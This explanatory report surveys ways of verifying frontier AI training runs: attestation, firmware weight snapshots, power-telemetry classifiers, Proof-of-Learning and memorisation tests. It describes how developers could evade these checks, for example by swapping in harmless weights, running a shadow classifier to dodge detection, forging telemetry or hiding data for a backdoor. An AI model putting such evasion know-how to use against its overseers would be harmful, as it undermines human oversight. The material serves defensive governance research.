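Ansari is still right that protection does not yet cover a whole frontier run. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need 139 racks, and gradients have to travel between them over a network outside the racks. The program in each rack would have to check the others' attestation reports, encrypt what it sends them, and add its own hashes to a joint record. Baker and colleagues suggest that the CPU in charge of a cluster track the participating chips and list them in the certificate, so that a missing or extra chip shows up. In a run of several months, some chips will fail and be replaced, and the list would have to record each change.

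The overhead of NVIDIA's protection seems tolerable, at least for running finished models. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that protection reduced a large language model's throughput on B300 GPUs by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number and length of simultaneous requests. The loss comes mainly from launching each piece of work and from encrypted transfers between CPU and GPU. NVIDIA did not test training. Training tends to use large pieces of work, which should reduce the overhead, but it also involves much more traffic between GPUs.

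### Protection for the wrong party

Companies have reasons to buy this hardware that are unrelated to verification. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Confidential computing ranked fourth among the most important priorities, as a way to protect weights, code and data while they are in use.

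The customer in these cases wants protection from whoever runs the data centre. In October 2026, NVIDIA launched a version of its confidential computing service called Confidential Bare Metal. It lets developers of frontier models run sensitive work on dedicated servers that belong to other companies, as reported in Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). NVIDIA says the developers operate and verify the environment themselves. But when a government wants to verify training, the developer is the Prover, and confidential computing protects its work from inspectors as well as thieves.

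Attestation helps a Verifier check a training run only if the measured software limits what the developer can do. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that a protected virtual machine can use the network and write to disk. If it includes a command line, the developer can log in after startup and run any program without changing the measurement. A Verifier can use the certificate to establish what ran only if the measured program either refuses new code or keeps a reliable record of what that code does.

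### Certificates from a fixed program

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that trains models for its users but does not accept their code. Users upload a dataset, a starting model and settings, and cannot log in to the machines. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, records details of the software environment, and hashes the data, the finished model and the test results. It then issues a signed "AI bill of materials", a standardised list of what went into the model. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signature and compare the listed hashes with the files. In tests, the platform reliably detected altered files, and producing the list added negligible overhead.

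AIBoMGen certifies training runs without a TEE. The platform is the root of trust, so anyone relying on a certificate has to trust the platform's operator. Vandendriessche and colleagues imagine a government consumer-protection agency in this role. That could work for a domestic regulator, but two rival states would struggle to agree on an operator. The platform also offers only approved TensorFlow programs that learn to classify items or predict numbers from tables and images. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a later version could accept a wider range of code by placing the training container inside a TEE.

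They compare AIBoMGen with three systems that already use trusted hardware:

- AICert uses a TPM's boot measurements to tie together the training settings, the hashes of the data and the finished weights. It handles fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model, inside one ready-made container.
- Laminator runs measuring code inside a TEE and issues "property cards" about a model's training, its behaviour in use and its statistical properties.
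- Atlas uses Intel's TDX and logs the steps of training and inference in a ledger that nobody can rewrite unnoticed.

AICert comes closest to the certificate described at the start of this section, but like AIBoMGen, it limits the user to a program chosen in advance. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that AICert gives only a coarse view of what happens during training. They add that most such systems tie users to particular hardware and assume nearly perfect TEEs, although researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract information from Intel's TEEs.

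### When the Prover writes the code

Frontier developers write their own training software, change it often and keep it secret, so they would be unlikely to accept a ready-made container. Baker and colleagues therefore put the trusted program one level lower, in the system software, and let the Prover load its own training code on top. Someone then has to test what the Prover declares about the contents of memory, and Baker and colleagues describe three ways to organise the tests:

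- The system software runs them on the cluster during training. This is the simplest arrangement, but a Prover who can read the software knows exactly what it has to evade.
- The Verifier runs its own tests inside a TEE, where the Prover cannot see all the details. The Prover will worry that a secret program might smuggle out its weights, so the two sides limit the answer to a few bits. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about 16 trillion bits at two bytes each, so a yes or a no gives away next to nothing.
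- The system software only signs a log of what happened. The Verifier tests the log later, either in a TEE or on a trusted cluster, a small isolated set of chips that both sides trust. This leaves time to invent better tests, but someone has to store the log securely.

Whichever arrangement they choose, the tests have to work even on training code that the Prover wrote to defeat them. Baker and colleagues give the example of a program that looks like ordinary training but overwrites the weights with values the Prover computed earlier and hid in the dataset. The dataset has room for them, since it takes up 60 terabytes and the trillion-parameter model above takes up only 2. A Prover that had secretly trained that model on prohibited data could run this program inside a TEE and obtain a certificate in which every hash is correct and the signature is genuine. The certificate would be valid because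 the program did produce those weights from that dataset, even though it only copied them.

Nobody yet has a reliable way to establish what the Prover's code does and where the real model and data are, even if the Verifier fully trusts the system software and that software can see the chip's memory and the kernels it runs. Baker and colleagues list this among the main unsolved problems of on-chip verification. The Prover may have deliberately disguised the code, model and data. Possible clues include the all-reduce operations of real training, which a Prover could imitate, and the way the code is divided into parts.

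A complete solution is impossible because, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide what every possible program does. But the Verifier does not need to handle every program. It could require code to follow a standard structure, with the gradient step in a fixed place and no other way to write to the weights, and refuse to certify anything it cannot analyze. This would be a compromise between AICert's single container and complete freedom for the Prover. Developers would have to give up some unusual techniques, and it is unclear how many they would accept losing.

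### Runs that leave no certificate

A Prover could also carry out a prohibited run properly and then delete its certificate. A protected counter on the chip would reveal the gap, and Baker and colleagues suggest alternatives. One is for the chip to keep its certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents without power. The Verifier would send the chip a password at startup and ask for it back later. If the chip still has the password, it has had power the whole time and should still have all its certificates. Another is offline licensing, in which chips regularly send off their certificates and lose some functions if no acknowledgement arrives in time.

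Shiina and colleagues built CORDE to address a similar problem with AI agents, which may pass a user's private information to outside services. The agent runs in one TEE and a ledger runs in another. The agent cannot send out anything derived from a user's data until the ledger has confirmed an entry with the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. In a test where agents often call outside services, this added 0.44% to the time per task. A training program could likewise release the finished weights only after the ledger has stored their certificate, so the Prover could not get the weights out without leaving an entry.

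The Prover might still keep two ledgers and show the Verifier only one. CORDE guards against this by tying each agent to the public key of a particular ledger, which the user checks before sending any data. For training, the Verifier would make the same check before the run begins.

These methods all depend on software that the Prover has agreed to run. On NVIDIA's GPUs, confidential computing is a mode that the owner turns on. With the mode off, the same chips can still train a model, but they issue no certificate. To catch such a run, the Verifier would have to make the certificate software compulsory on every chip, or find chip-hours that the Prover's certificates do not cover.

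## How could attested firmware keep a record of training?

Shavit's March 2023 design puts the record-keeping in the chip's firmware, below any software the owner installs. The owner could run any training code, with no special mode to turn on or off, and the firmware would occasionally record a trace of whatever model was in the chip's memory.

### From a chip's memory to a logged hash

The weights of a large model do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them into weight shards and place one on each chip. A shard is a list of millions or billions of numbers. Every gradient step changes these numbers, so each chip always holds the latest values from the run.

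The firmware takes a weight snapshot in five steps:

1. At a random moment, the firmware interrupts the chip and freezes its work.
2. The chip sends a copy of its shard, ω, to the host CPU, which saves it in storage that the Prover controls.
3. The firmware uses the chip's own processor to compute the hash h = H(ω).
4. The firmware either writes h to permanent memory that no other software can change, or signs h with the chip's private key and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts.
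5. The chip resumes work. If it sent the hash to a server, it must first receive an acknowledgement.

Keeping the hash on the chip suits a data centre that has no outside connection for security reasons, since an inspector can read the log later. Sending the hash to an outside server puts it beyond the Prover's reach immediately, but a fault in the network or server would halt training.

The Verifier does not need its own copy of the weights, because the hash commits the Prover to them. When the Verifier asks for the shard behind a particular hash, only the original weights will match that hash. A Prover that has deleted the shard cannot supply it, and Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

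This firmware is a trusted recording program that copies and hashes numbers without having to track what the training code does. Attestation shows that the chip loaded the logging firmware, and the hash ties the chip to one model. For this to work, secure boot must block unsigned firmware, and chipmakers must sign only versions that keep the log. For an AI chip that lacks attestation hardware, Shavit suggests permanently attaching the chip to a host CPU that has this hardware and running the logging on the CPU.

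### What a shard identifies

Even with each weight rounded to a single bit, a shard of a million weights can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ values. The settings, the random seed and the order of the data almost completely determine which one a run produces, so two runs that differ in any of these will almost certainly have different shards.

The Verifier can learn very little from a shard alone, because it does not know the rest of the weights or even how many other shards there are. The Prover must explain each hash with a training transcript containing the settings, the seed, the ordered data and intermediate weights. A genuine transcript shows how much computation the run used and what data went in. Whether a Prover could invent a false transcript that leads to the same shard is a separate and harder problem.

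The Prover has to keep the whole shard because training is not perfectly repeatable. Tiny differences in hardware arithmetic make two repetitions of the same run drift apart, so their hashes would not match. The Verifier therefore uses the hash only to confirm that the Prover has handed over the right shard. It can then compare the numbers in the shard with the result of a re-run, allowing for a small difference.

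### Random timing and its cost

If the firmware took snapshots on a schedule, the Prover could swap in harmless weights just beforehand and restore the real ones afterwards. Shavit therefore gives every clock cycle the same small probability of triggering a snapshot. To average one snapshot every ten days on a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles per second, that probability is about one in 1.5 quadrillion. The Prover can't use the time since the last snapshot to predict the next, because even after ten days without one, the average wait is still ten days.

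At this rate, 1,000 chips produce about 3,000 hashes in 30 days. The number on each chip follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3, so each chip has an e⁻³, or about 5%, chance of having none. About 950 chips would hold at least one hash, and inspectors could examine a random sample of them.

Storage is cheap. The 3,000 hashes fit in 100 kilobytes. If a trillion-parameter model is split across the chips, each shard takes up 2 gigabytes, and the 3,000 copies of one shard take up 6 terabytes.

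Lost time could matter more, because chips in a training run exchange results at every step, so when one freezes, all the others may have to wait. The length of the pause depends mostly on how fast the firmware can hash the shard. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that a CPU needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. The paper also presents software that hashes on the GPU. Its fastest method was 11 to 269 times as fast as a CPU, depending on the model and the hash function. A 269-fold speedup would cut 26 seconds to about a tenth of a second.

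The table shows the share of training time lost at 0.1 snapshots per chip per day if every pause stops the whole run. The percentages account for overlapping pauses.

| Chips in the run | Pauses per day | Time lost with 1-second pauses | Time lost with 26-second pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.2% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 11% | 95% |

Shavit expects Provers to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one, so hashing on the CPU would be too slow for a large cluster. The Verifier could also make snapshots rarer, but at 0.01 per day, only 26% of chips would hold a hash after 30 days, and inspectors would have to examine more chips. Shavit considers letting a trusted server trigger less frequent snapshots, but the Prover could hold back the server's signal while swapping the weights.

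The new hashing software solves the problem of speed but not of trust. Gan and Ghodsi wanted to protect people from downloading tampered model files, so they assume that whoever runs the software is honest. Their program copies the private signing key into GPU memory, where a dishonest owner could look for it. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, describe similar software from Intel Labs. They plan to run the hashing inside a TEE that extends from the CPU to the GPU, but list hardware attestation of the hashing as a future capability.

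### Finding the weights

The firmware also needs the location of the weights in memory, which varies between training programs. The Prover could keep a small, harmless model in memory and give the firmware that model's location instead. The log would then contain correct hashes of the harmless model rather than the one being trained.

Even an honest program scatters a model's weights across memory. Gan and Ghodsi explain that PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common training libraries, store each layer in one block but place the blocks wherever there is room. Gathering the layers before hashing takes extra memory equal to the size of the model, which a chip may not have during training. Their fastest method leaves the layers in place and finds them with a table of addresses, but the training software supplies those addresses, so a Prover could falsify them.

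Shavit proposes two solutions. In the less intrusive one, the firmware logs the memory regions that the Prover says contain the weights, along with a copy of the compiled code running on the chip. The Verifier later matches this code to source code from the Prover and analyzes how it allocates memory. Changes to libraries such as PyTorch could make that analysis easier. If the Prover will not reveal its source code, the two sides need a confidential way to do this check. Developers can write whatever code they like under this method, but the Verifier may discover a false declaration only after the model is finished and its owner has made copies.

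The alternative is to certify the memory layout in advance. A server that the Verifier trusts checks that a program keeps its weights in a specified region, then signs the program. The firmware runs only programs with this signature. Shavit compares this to the way iPhones use Apple's App Store to run only signed programs. This approach would prevent false declarations instead of catching them afterwards, but developers would need a new signature each time they changed the code on the chip.

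### Firmware that does not keep the log

Chips may still accept validly signed firmware from before logging began. Shavit proposes anti-rollback protection, which stops a chip from returning to an earlier version. A Prover might also delay installing the logging firmware until just before an inspection, so chips may need to attest remotely, well in advance, that they have installed it.

Shavit cites NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining as a precedent for compulsory firmware. NVIDIA wanted its new RTX 3060 graphics card to go to gamers rather than miners. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that the card's driver would detect features of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the mining speed by about half. The company said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware would stop anyone from removing the limit.

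About a month later, NVIDIA itself released a test version of the driver without the limit. HotHardware noted in *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* that miners could still get this driver from other websites. NVIDIA then restored the limit, but only for cards it had yet to make. AnandTech guessed in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* that the company had burned tiny fuses in the new chips so they would reject older firmware, which also ruled out the older drivers.

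The precedent shows that a chipmaker can build a restriction into a mass-market product, but that one careless release can undo it on every card already sold. A logging scheme would have the same weakness. If a chipmaker signed a firmware version that kept no log, Provers could save a copy and use it on any chip that still accepted it.

A chipmaker might also work with the Prover to hide a backdoor in the firmware, such as a secret command that turns off logging. Attestation would not reveal the backdoor, because the chip would be running exactly the version that the Verifier had approved. Shavit's partial answer is that chipmakers could use open-source designs for the root of trust, such as Google's OpenTitan, so that the Verifier can check them for backdoors. The Verifier would need to examine the logging firmware just as closely, and Shavit leaves wider attacks on the supply chain unsolved.

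Despite these problems, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated the feasibility of on-chip weight logging as medium and estimated that it would take one to five years to develop. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. They thought logging was probably worth trying on existing chips, although stronger chip security would make it more useful. They also described a secure processor that sits beside an existing chip in a tamper-proof box and can save snapshots of the chip's memory. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years.

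### Exempt chips

If the firmware took a snapshot while an AI chip was running a climate simulation, the Prover would have no training transcript to explain it. A Prover hiding a training run could falsely claim that its snapshots came from a simulation too. Shavit concedes that there is no straightforward way to tell which kind of job a chip is running. Shavit would also like to exempt chips used for education and small experiments, where compliance would be too burdensome.

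Some chips would therefore have to run without the log, and the Verifier could rule out prohibited training only on the chips that the Prover let it monitor. If a Prover exempted 1,000 of its 10,000 chips, those 1,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold, in about 290 days. Shavit hopes that Verifiers would use their leverage to have more chips monitored over time.

Several measures could shrink the exemption. Chips for small experiments could have restricted connections so that they cannot join a large run, although Shavit does not say how a Verifier would later confirm how they were connected. Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for the chip, could sign programs that do not train models. Inference is the easiest case, because the weights are in memory and the Verifier can trace them to the run that produced them.

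Shavit's broadest suggestion is for every chip to save occasional copies of its memory and code, whatever it is doing. Analysts would decide later which copies came from large training runs. No chip would then need an exemption, but storage would cost more. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 3,000 full copies would take up 240 terabytes instead of 6. The approach also depends on analysts recognising disguised training code.

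Scher and Thiergart considered blocking training on some chips by prohibiting backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients. They rated the feasibility of this as low, estimated that it would take 2 to 15 years to develop, and thought it might be impossible because backpropagation uses arithmetic so similar to that of other workloads.

### Recognising training from its physical effects

Researchers have also tried to identify training from its effects on the chip, such as power use, without looking at code or weights. In April 2026, Ansari reported that classifiers had reached 95% accuracy in data centres whose users had no reason to disguise their work, but that nobody had systematically tested them against evasion. Results of such tests appeared within months.

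Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings per second, including power, temperature and memory use, from nine types of NVIDIA GPU. They trained a classifier on these readings, then over five rounds invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier on the disguises. The classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several GPUs at once, even when its training data did not include that disguise.

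The classifier did worst when the evader could study its inner workings. In one attack, the evader ran a copy of the classifier alongside the hidden training and switched to other work whenever the copy's output suggested training. Against new disguises of this sort, detection fell to between 43% and 87%. The lowest figure was for large amounts of inference mixed with LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. This result matters less for rules on the largest runs, because a developer cannot build a frontier model from scratch that way.

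Training is hard to hide because computing the gradients takes about twice as much work as running the model. For the same amount of text, training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference. A Prover can spread the extra energy use over time, but this slows training.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle than one would expect from the headline accuracy. The classifier misclassified other work as training about 3% of the time, so if 10,000 chips were all running permitted work, it would wrongly flag about 300 at any given moment.

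The readings also come from software that the owner controls, so the owner could forge them or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that their method needs signed reports, secure boot for the monitoring software, and a tamper-resistant way to read the counters. A classifier on the chip would therefore need much the same protection as the snapshot firmware. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looks for signs of heavy use in the timing of computations and memory access, which a Verifier could observe without trusted firmware.

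In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 instead of relying on the chip's own readings. Using five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished between training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy for models outside its training data. The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power when the chip updated the weights. Their four methods of disguising training reduced its speed by 28% to 69%. With the same reduction on a large cluster, the 29-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take between 40 and 94 days.

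Kimpson asked the narrower question of whether the current matched the work that the owner had declared. This could suit a climate-modelling centre, because inspectors could record its normal jobs and would not need examples of every way of disguising training. On one GPU running a small language model, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared inference, usually within about three seconds.

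The method depends on the recordings of permitted work containing no training. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one form of hidden training completely and raised no alarms that would have revealed the fault. Without the added training, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it is typical, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

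## How can a verifier check that a training record is true?

A hash in a chip's log commits the Prover to one weight shard but contains no information about the run that produced it. The Verifier needs the training transcript to learn about the run, but the Prover supplies that transcript and may have falsified it. The simplest falsification Shavit mentions is to claim that a shard is the random starting weights of a run that had not begun training.

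Repeating the whole run and comparing the results would take the Verifier far too much computing power. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government doing this routinely would need as much as all AI developers combined. Even an honest Prover would fail the comparison, because no two repetitions of a run match exactly. Researchers have therefore looked for checks that cover only part of a run and tolerate small differences.

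### Re-running parts of a run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted to settle disputes over stolen models. A thief has the finished weights, but only the real owner has a record of how training reached them. Their method, Proof-of-Learning, requires the owner to save four things during training:

- a copy of all the weights every k steps, called a checkpoint
- a list of the examples used in each step
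- hashes of those examples
- the settings

The verifier first checks that the starting weights look like random draws from the distribution named in the settings. In tests on two image-recognition networks, a statistical check detected non-random weights after an average of seven training steps for one network and one step for the other. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.

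The Verifier then chooses some segments, each of which is the stretch of k steps between two neighbouring checkpoints. It loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, repeats the k steps with the recorded data and settings, and compares its result W′ with the Prover's next checkpoint W. The segment passes if

‖W′ − W‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for distance, usually the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Suppose a model has two weights, and the Prover reported 0.50 and −0.20 while the Verifier calculated 0.53 and −0.16. The differences are 0.03 and 0.04, so the distance is 0.05. The segment would pass if ε were 0.1 and fail if ε were 0.01.

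Jia and colleagues re-run the segments with the largest changes in weights, because honest training moves in small steps and a false record is likely to contain jumps. The Verifier could also choose at random. If a share p of the segments is false, n random checks find at least one with a probability of

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of segments are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a run with 10,000 segments, those checks require 3% of the original computation. Cankaya and colleagues, who apply the same formula to records of data-centre traffic, note that the number of checks needed does not depend on the total volume. But if only ten of the 10,000 segments are false, the chance that 300 checks find one falls to about 26%, and if only one is false, it falls to 3%.

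The Prover has to store all the checkpoints because it does not know which ones the Verifier will ask for. For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per weight, 10,000 checkpoints take up 20 petabytes. Many developers train with Adam, an update rule that keeps two more numbers for every weight, and Shavit notes that the Prover should save those too. That brings the total to about 60 petabytes if all the numbers have the same precision. Cankaya and colleagues give an early-2026 price of €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, so the storage would cost about €1.1 million, which is small compared with the cost of training such a model.

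### How much difference to allow

Jia and colleagues showed experimentally why the segments have to be short. They trained each network for 78,000 steps and compared the errors from re-running it with the distance between two independently trained models. When they re-ran the smaller network one step at a time, the largest error was about 0.1% of that distance. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order, the result was 96% as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. Saving checkpoints about once per pass through the data, or every 390 steps, still kept the error well below the distance between independently trained models.

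Other researchers soon showed that they could spoof the early Proof-of-Learning schemes with less computation than honest training requires. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) traced the weakness to gaps in the theory of deep learning.

For any required rate of accepting honest steps, there is provably a smallest workable ε, but nobody knows how to calculate it, because the noise depends on the hardware, the software and the stage of training. If ε is too large, false segments can pass, and if it is too small, honest ones fail. If half of the false segments pass, the probability of detection in the example above falls from 95% to 78%. If one honest segment in a thousand fails, 300 checks will raise a false alarm in about a quarter of honest runs.

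There is also no known way to select a few segments whose correctness guarantees that of the rest. If the selection rule is public, such as taking the largest changes, a Prover may be able to influence which segments are selected. Random selection avoids this but can easily miss a record that is false in only one place. Nobody has proved that someone who already knows the final weights must do as much work as the original training to construct a valid transcript.

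Fang and colleagues suggest adjusting the tolerance ε to the size of each change in the weights, so that the recomputed change must also point in roughly the same direction as the recorded one. This stopped every attack they knew of. They still concluded that a provably robust check will require a better understanding of how deep learning works.

### When the Prover has the true record

A thief in the original Proof-of-Learning setting doesn't know how the owner trained the model, and has no reason to spend more on a false proof than honest training would cost. A Prover who has broken a treaty is in a stronger position because it knows the true transcript and might be willing to pay double the cost of the run to hide it.

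Shavit therefore defines a stricter problem, Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A solution consists of a procedure R, which the Prover follows when training and reporting, and a procedure V, with which the Verifier checks the transcript. V must accept true transcripts with high probability, and the pair must meet two conditions:

- It is J-efficient if V takes at most J time.
- It is F-hard if no method that takes less than F time can turn the true transcript into a substantially different one that V accepts with more than a set probability.

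"Substantially different" means that the data or the settings differ by more than an agreed amount, so a few wrong entries among billions do not count. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the 300 checks above would put J at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. F should be far above 10²⁵ FLOP, because a state willing to do the run twice would not be deterred if faking a transcript took only as much compute as the run. No one has found a procedure with a proven F of this size, and Shavit left the problem to future work.

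The Verifier also sees only one shard of the true weights. A Prover might find it easier to match that shard than the whole model, since it could invent the rest of the weights. Shavit expects this forgery to be about as hard as falsifying a complete transcript, because the invented weights would also need a believable training history, but offers only an intuition, not a proof.

It helps the Verifier that the Prover must hand over its transcript without knowing which tests the Verifier will use. Shavit compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does not reveal all its methods of detecting nuclear activity. A state might avoid cheating because it suspects that a test exists. But secret tests would be harder to use in a dispute, because the Verifier would have to reveal a test to convince anyone else of its result.

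### Fixing the start and the data in advance

The Verifier can also make false transcripts harder to construct by restricting how honest Provers train. Shavit would require every run to generate its starting weights from a short random seed with a publicly known generator. The Verifier can then repeat the calculation and check that the weights match exactly, which is much stronger evidence than a statistical test of whether they look random. The rule also stops a Prover from disguising one long run as several short ones.

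Choi and colleagues go further and calculate the seed from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁) || H(d₂) || … || H(dₙ) || r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the items in the dataset, and r is a 32-bit number that the Prover chooses to allow several experiments on the same data. The seed s determines both the starting weights and the order in which training uses the data. If the Prover changes a single comma in one document, the starting weights and the order both become completely different.

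This makes it hard to invent a dataset that leads to weights the Prover already has. The Prover would need to fit the data to the weights at each step, but it can't know the weights or the order until the dataset is complete, and any later change to the data changes both again. It could try different values of r, but r has only about 4.3 billion possible values, while even 20 items can be ordered in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways.

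Shavit instead proposes that the chip's firmware log a hash of the data and settings when training starts. The entry's position in the log shows that the Prover chose the data and settings before the chip took its snapshots of the weights. When training starts, the Prover does not know how the weights will develop or when the firmware will record them.

Neither method works for online reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the attempts become the next training data. Because the data depend on the model's current weights, nobody can hash the data before the run starts. Choi and colleagues' method can handle data that arrive in large batches by calculating a new seed for each batch, but each batch must be complete before training on it begins. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to teach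 models to reason and use tools, so this limitation affects an important part of frontier training.

A Prover could instead commit to the tasks, the scoring program and the random seed. The Verifier would then regenerate a sample of the attempts from a checkpoint and repeat the training steps. It would need to reproduce the model's output exactly, because one different word early in an attempt can change everything after it.

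### Testing whether a model saw its data

Re-running a segment is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a test cheap enough to apply to every segment. They found one in the way that models briefly memorise their training data. They measure memorisation of an item d as

M(d) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

Loss measures the error that training tries to reduce. If a model's average loss is 3.2 on text it has never seen and 3.0 on document d, then its memorisation of d, written M(d), is 0.2. Memorisation of a document tends to jump just after the model trains on it and then fade. If the transcript is true, memorisation of the data reported for each segment should therefore be strongest at the next checkpoint.

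The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Choi and colleagues trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose developers had released the exact order of the data. The effect appeared in all of them and became clearer as the models got larger, though it weakened near the end of training. Testing 1% of the data in each segment takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

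They then altered transcripts in four ways to see which false records the Verifier could detect.

| False record | Memorisation test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The beginning of one run joined to the end of another | Memorisation of earlier data stops abruptly at the join | An unusually large change in the weights |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | The expected memorisation is missing | Re-running the segment |
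| Training on extra, undeclared data | No visible difference | Re-running the segment, if the Verifier picks the right one |
| Skipping some of the declared data | Too many items show little or no memorisation | Re-running the segment |

The test for skipped data compares each item's jump in memorisation with the jumps for unseen text. If the model skipped a whole segment, about 10% of the segment's items should have jumps as small as the lowest tenth of those for unseen text. If the model trained on everything, hardly any should. If 4% do, the Prover skipped at most about 40% of the segment (4% divided by 10%). Across 20 random seeds, this calculation separated honest segments from ones in which the Prover had skipped as little as 5% of the data.

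Undeclared data is the most serious gap, because many rules concern data that a Prover would want to hide. The Verifier can't test for memorisation of documents it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text, or 5% more data in the form of computer code, re-running a segment revealed the addition. But they concede that a Prover could escape detection by adding a modest amount to a few segments. They also can't detect small additions such as a copyrighted book or the examples needed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

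Even 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token dataset is 15 billion tokens, more than GPT-2 was trained on in the whole experiment. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, that experiment used about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a run at the EU threshold would use about 1.5 million times as much compute. The trend in the Pythia models is encouraging, but it covers models only up to about a billion parameters, and frontier models are much larger.

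*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists verifying training data as an unsolved problem, along with the opposite problem of showing that a model did not train on a particular dataset. A Prover could show this by handing over a complete and true transcript, but the memorisation test cannot establish that a transcript is complete.

### Making a re-run exact

Most of these methods would be stronger if a re-run gave exactly the same weights. The Verifier could then set the tolerance ε to zero, or compare hashes, and errors in a false segment could not be mistaken for noise.

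Re-runs differ because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU divides long sums among thousands of parallel threads. Different GPU models divide them differently, and delays in reading memory can also change the order of addition.

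In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) remove these differences by calculating with more digits than the model needs and rounding after each layer. Most of the errors are in the extra digits, so rounding removes them. But this can fail when a value is close to a rounding boundary. If the trainer's GPU calculates 2.4999 and the auditor's calculates 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3, and the two runs begin to diverge. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

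They tested this on three types of NVIDIA GPU with two models. They trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 23 million parameters, from scratch, and fine-tuned a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters on Shakespeare. Every pair of GPU types produced identical weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. A dishonest trainer could falsify the rounding log, but could only use this to choose among slightly different results of training with the agreed data and settings.

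Exact results also make it easier to settle disputes. In the rounding-log scheme, the auditor repeats the entire run, and both sides arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a tree. If the top hashes differ, they work down the tree to find the first checkpoint where they disagree. With 10,000 checkpoints, this takes about 14 comparisons. A judge then needs to repeat only the segment just before that checkpoint to see who is right. A verifier that could not repeat the entire run could use the same log to check a random sample of segments.

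The log's size is the main obstacle to using this method on a large model. For GPT-2, the log took up at least 18 megabytes per step, or about 35 kilobytes per token. Training on 15 trillion tokens at that rate would produce about 530 petabytes, and a frontier model calculates many more intermediate values per token than GPT-2 does. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of the logged decisions per step, so predicting which ones matter could make the log far smaller. Srivastava and colleagues left this to later work, along with training spread over many machines.

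Progress since then has mostly come from controlling the order of the calculations. Cankaya and colleagues report that many of the fastest programs for running a finished model already give exactly repeatable results when the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software for its V4 model that gives the same result whatever the batch size, reportedly with little loss of speed. This shows that exact repetition is possible for a large commercial model.

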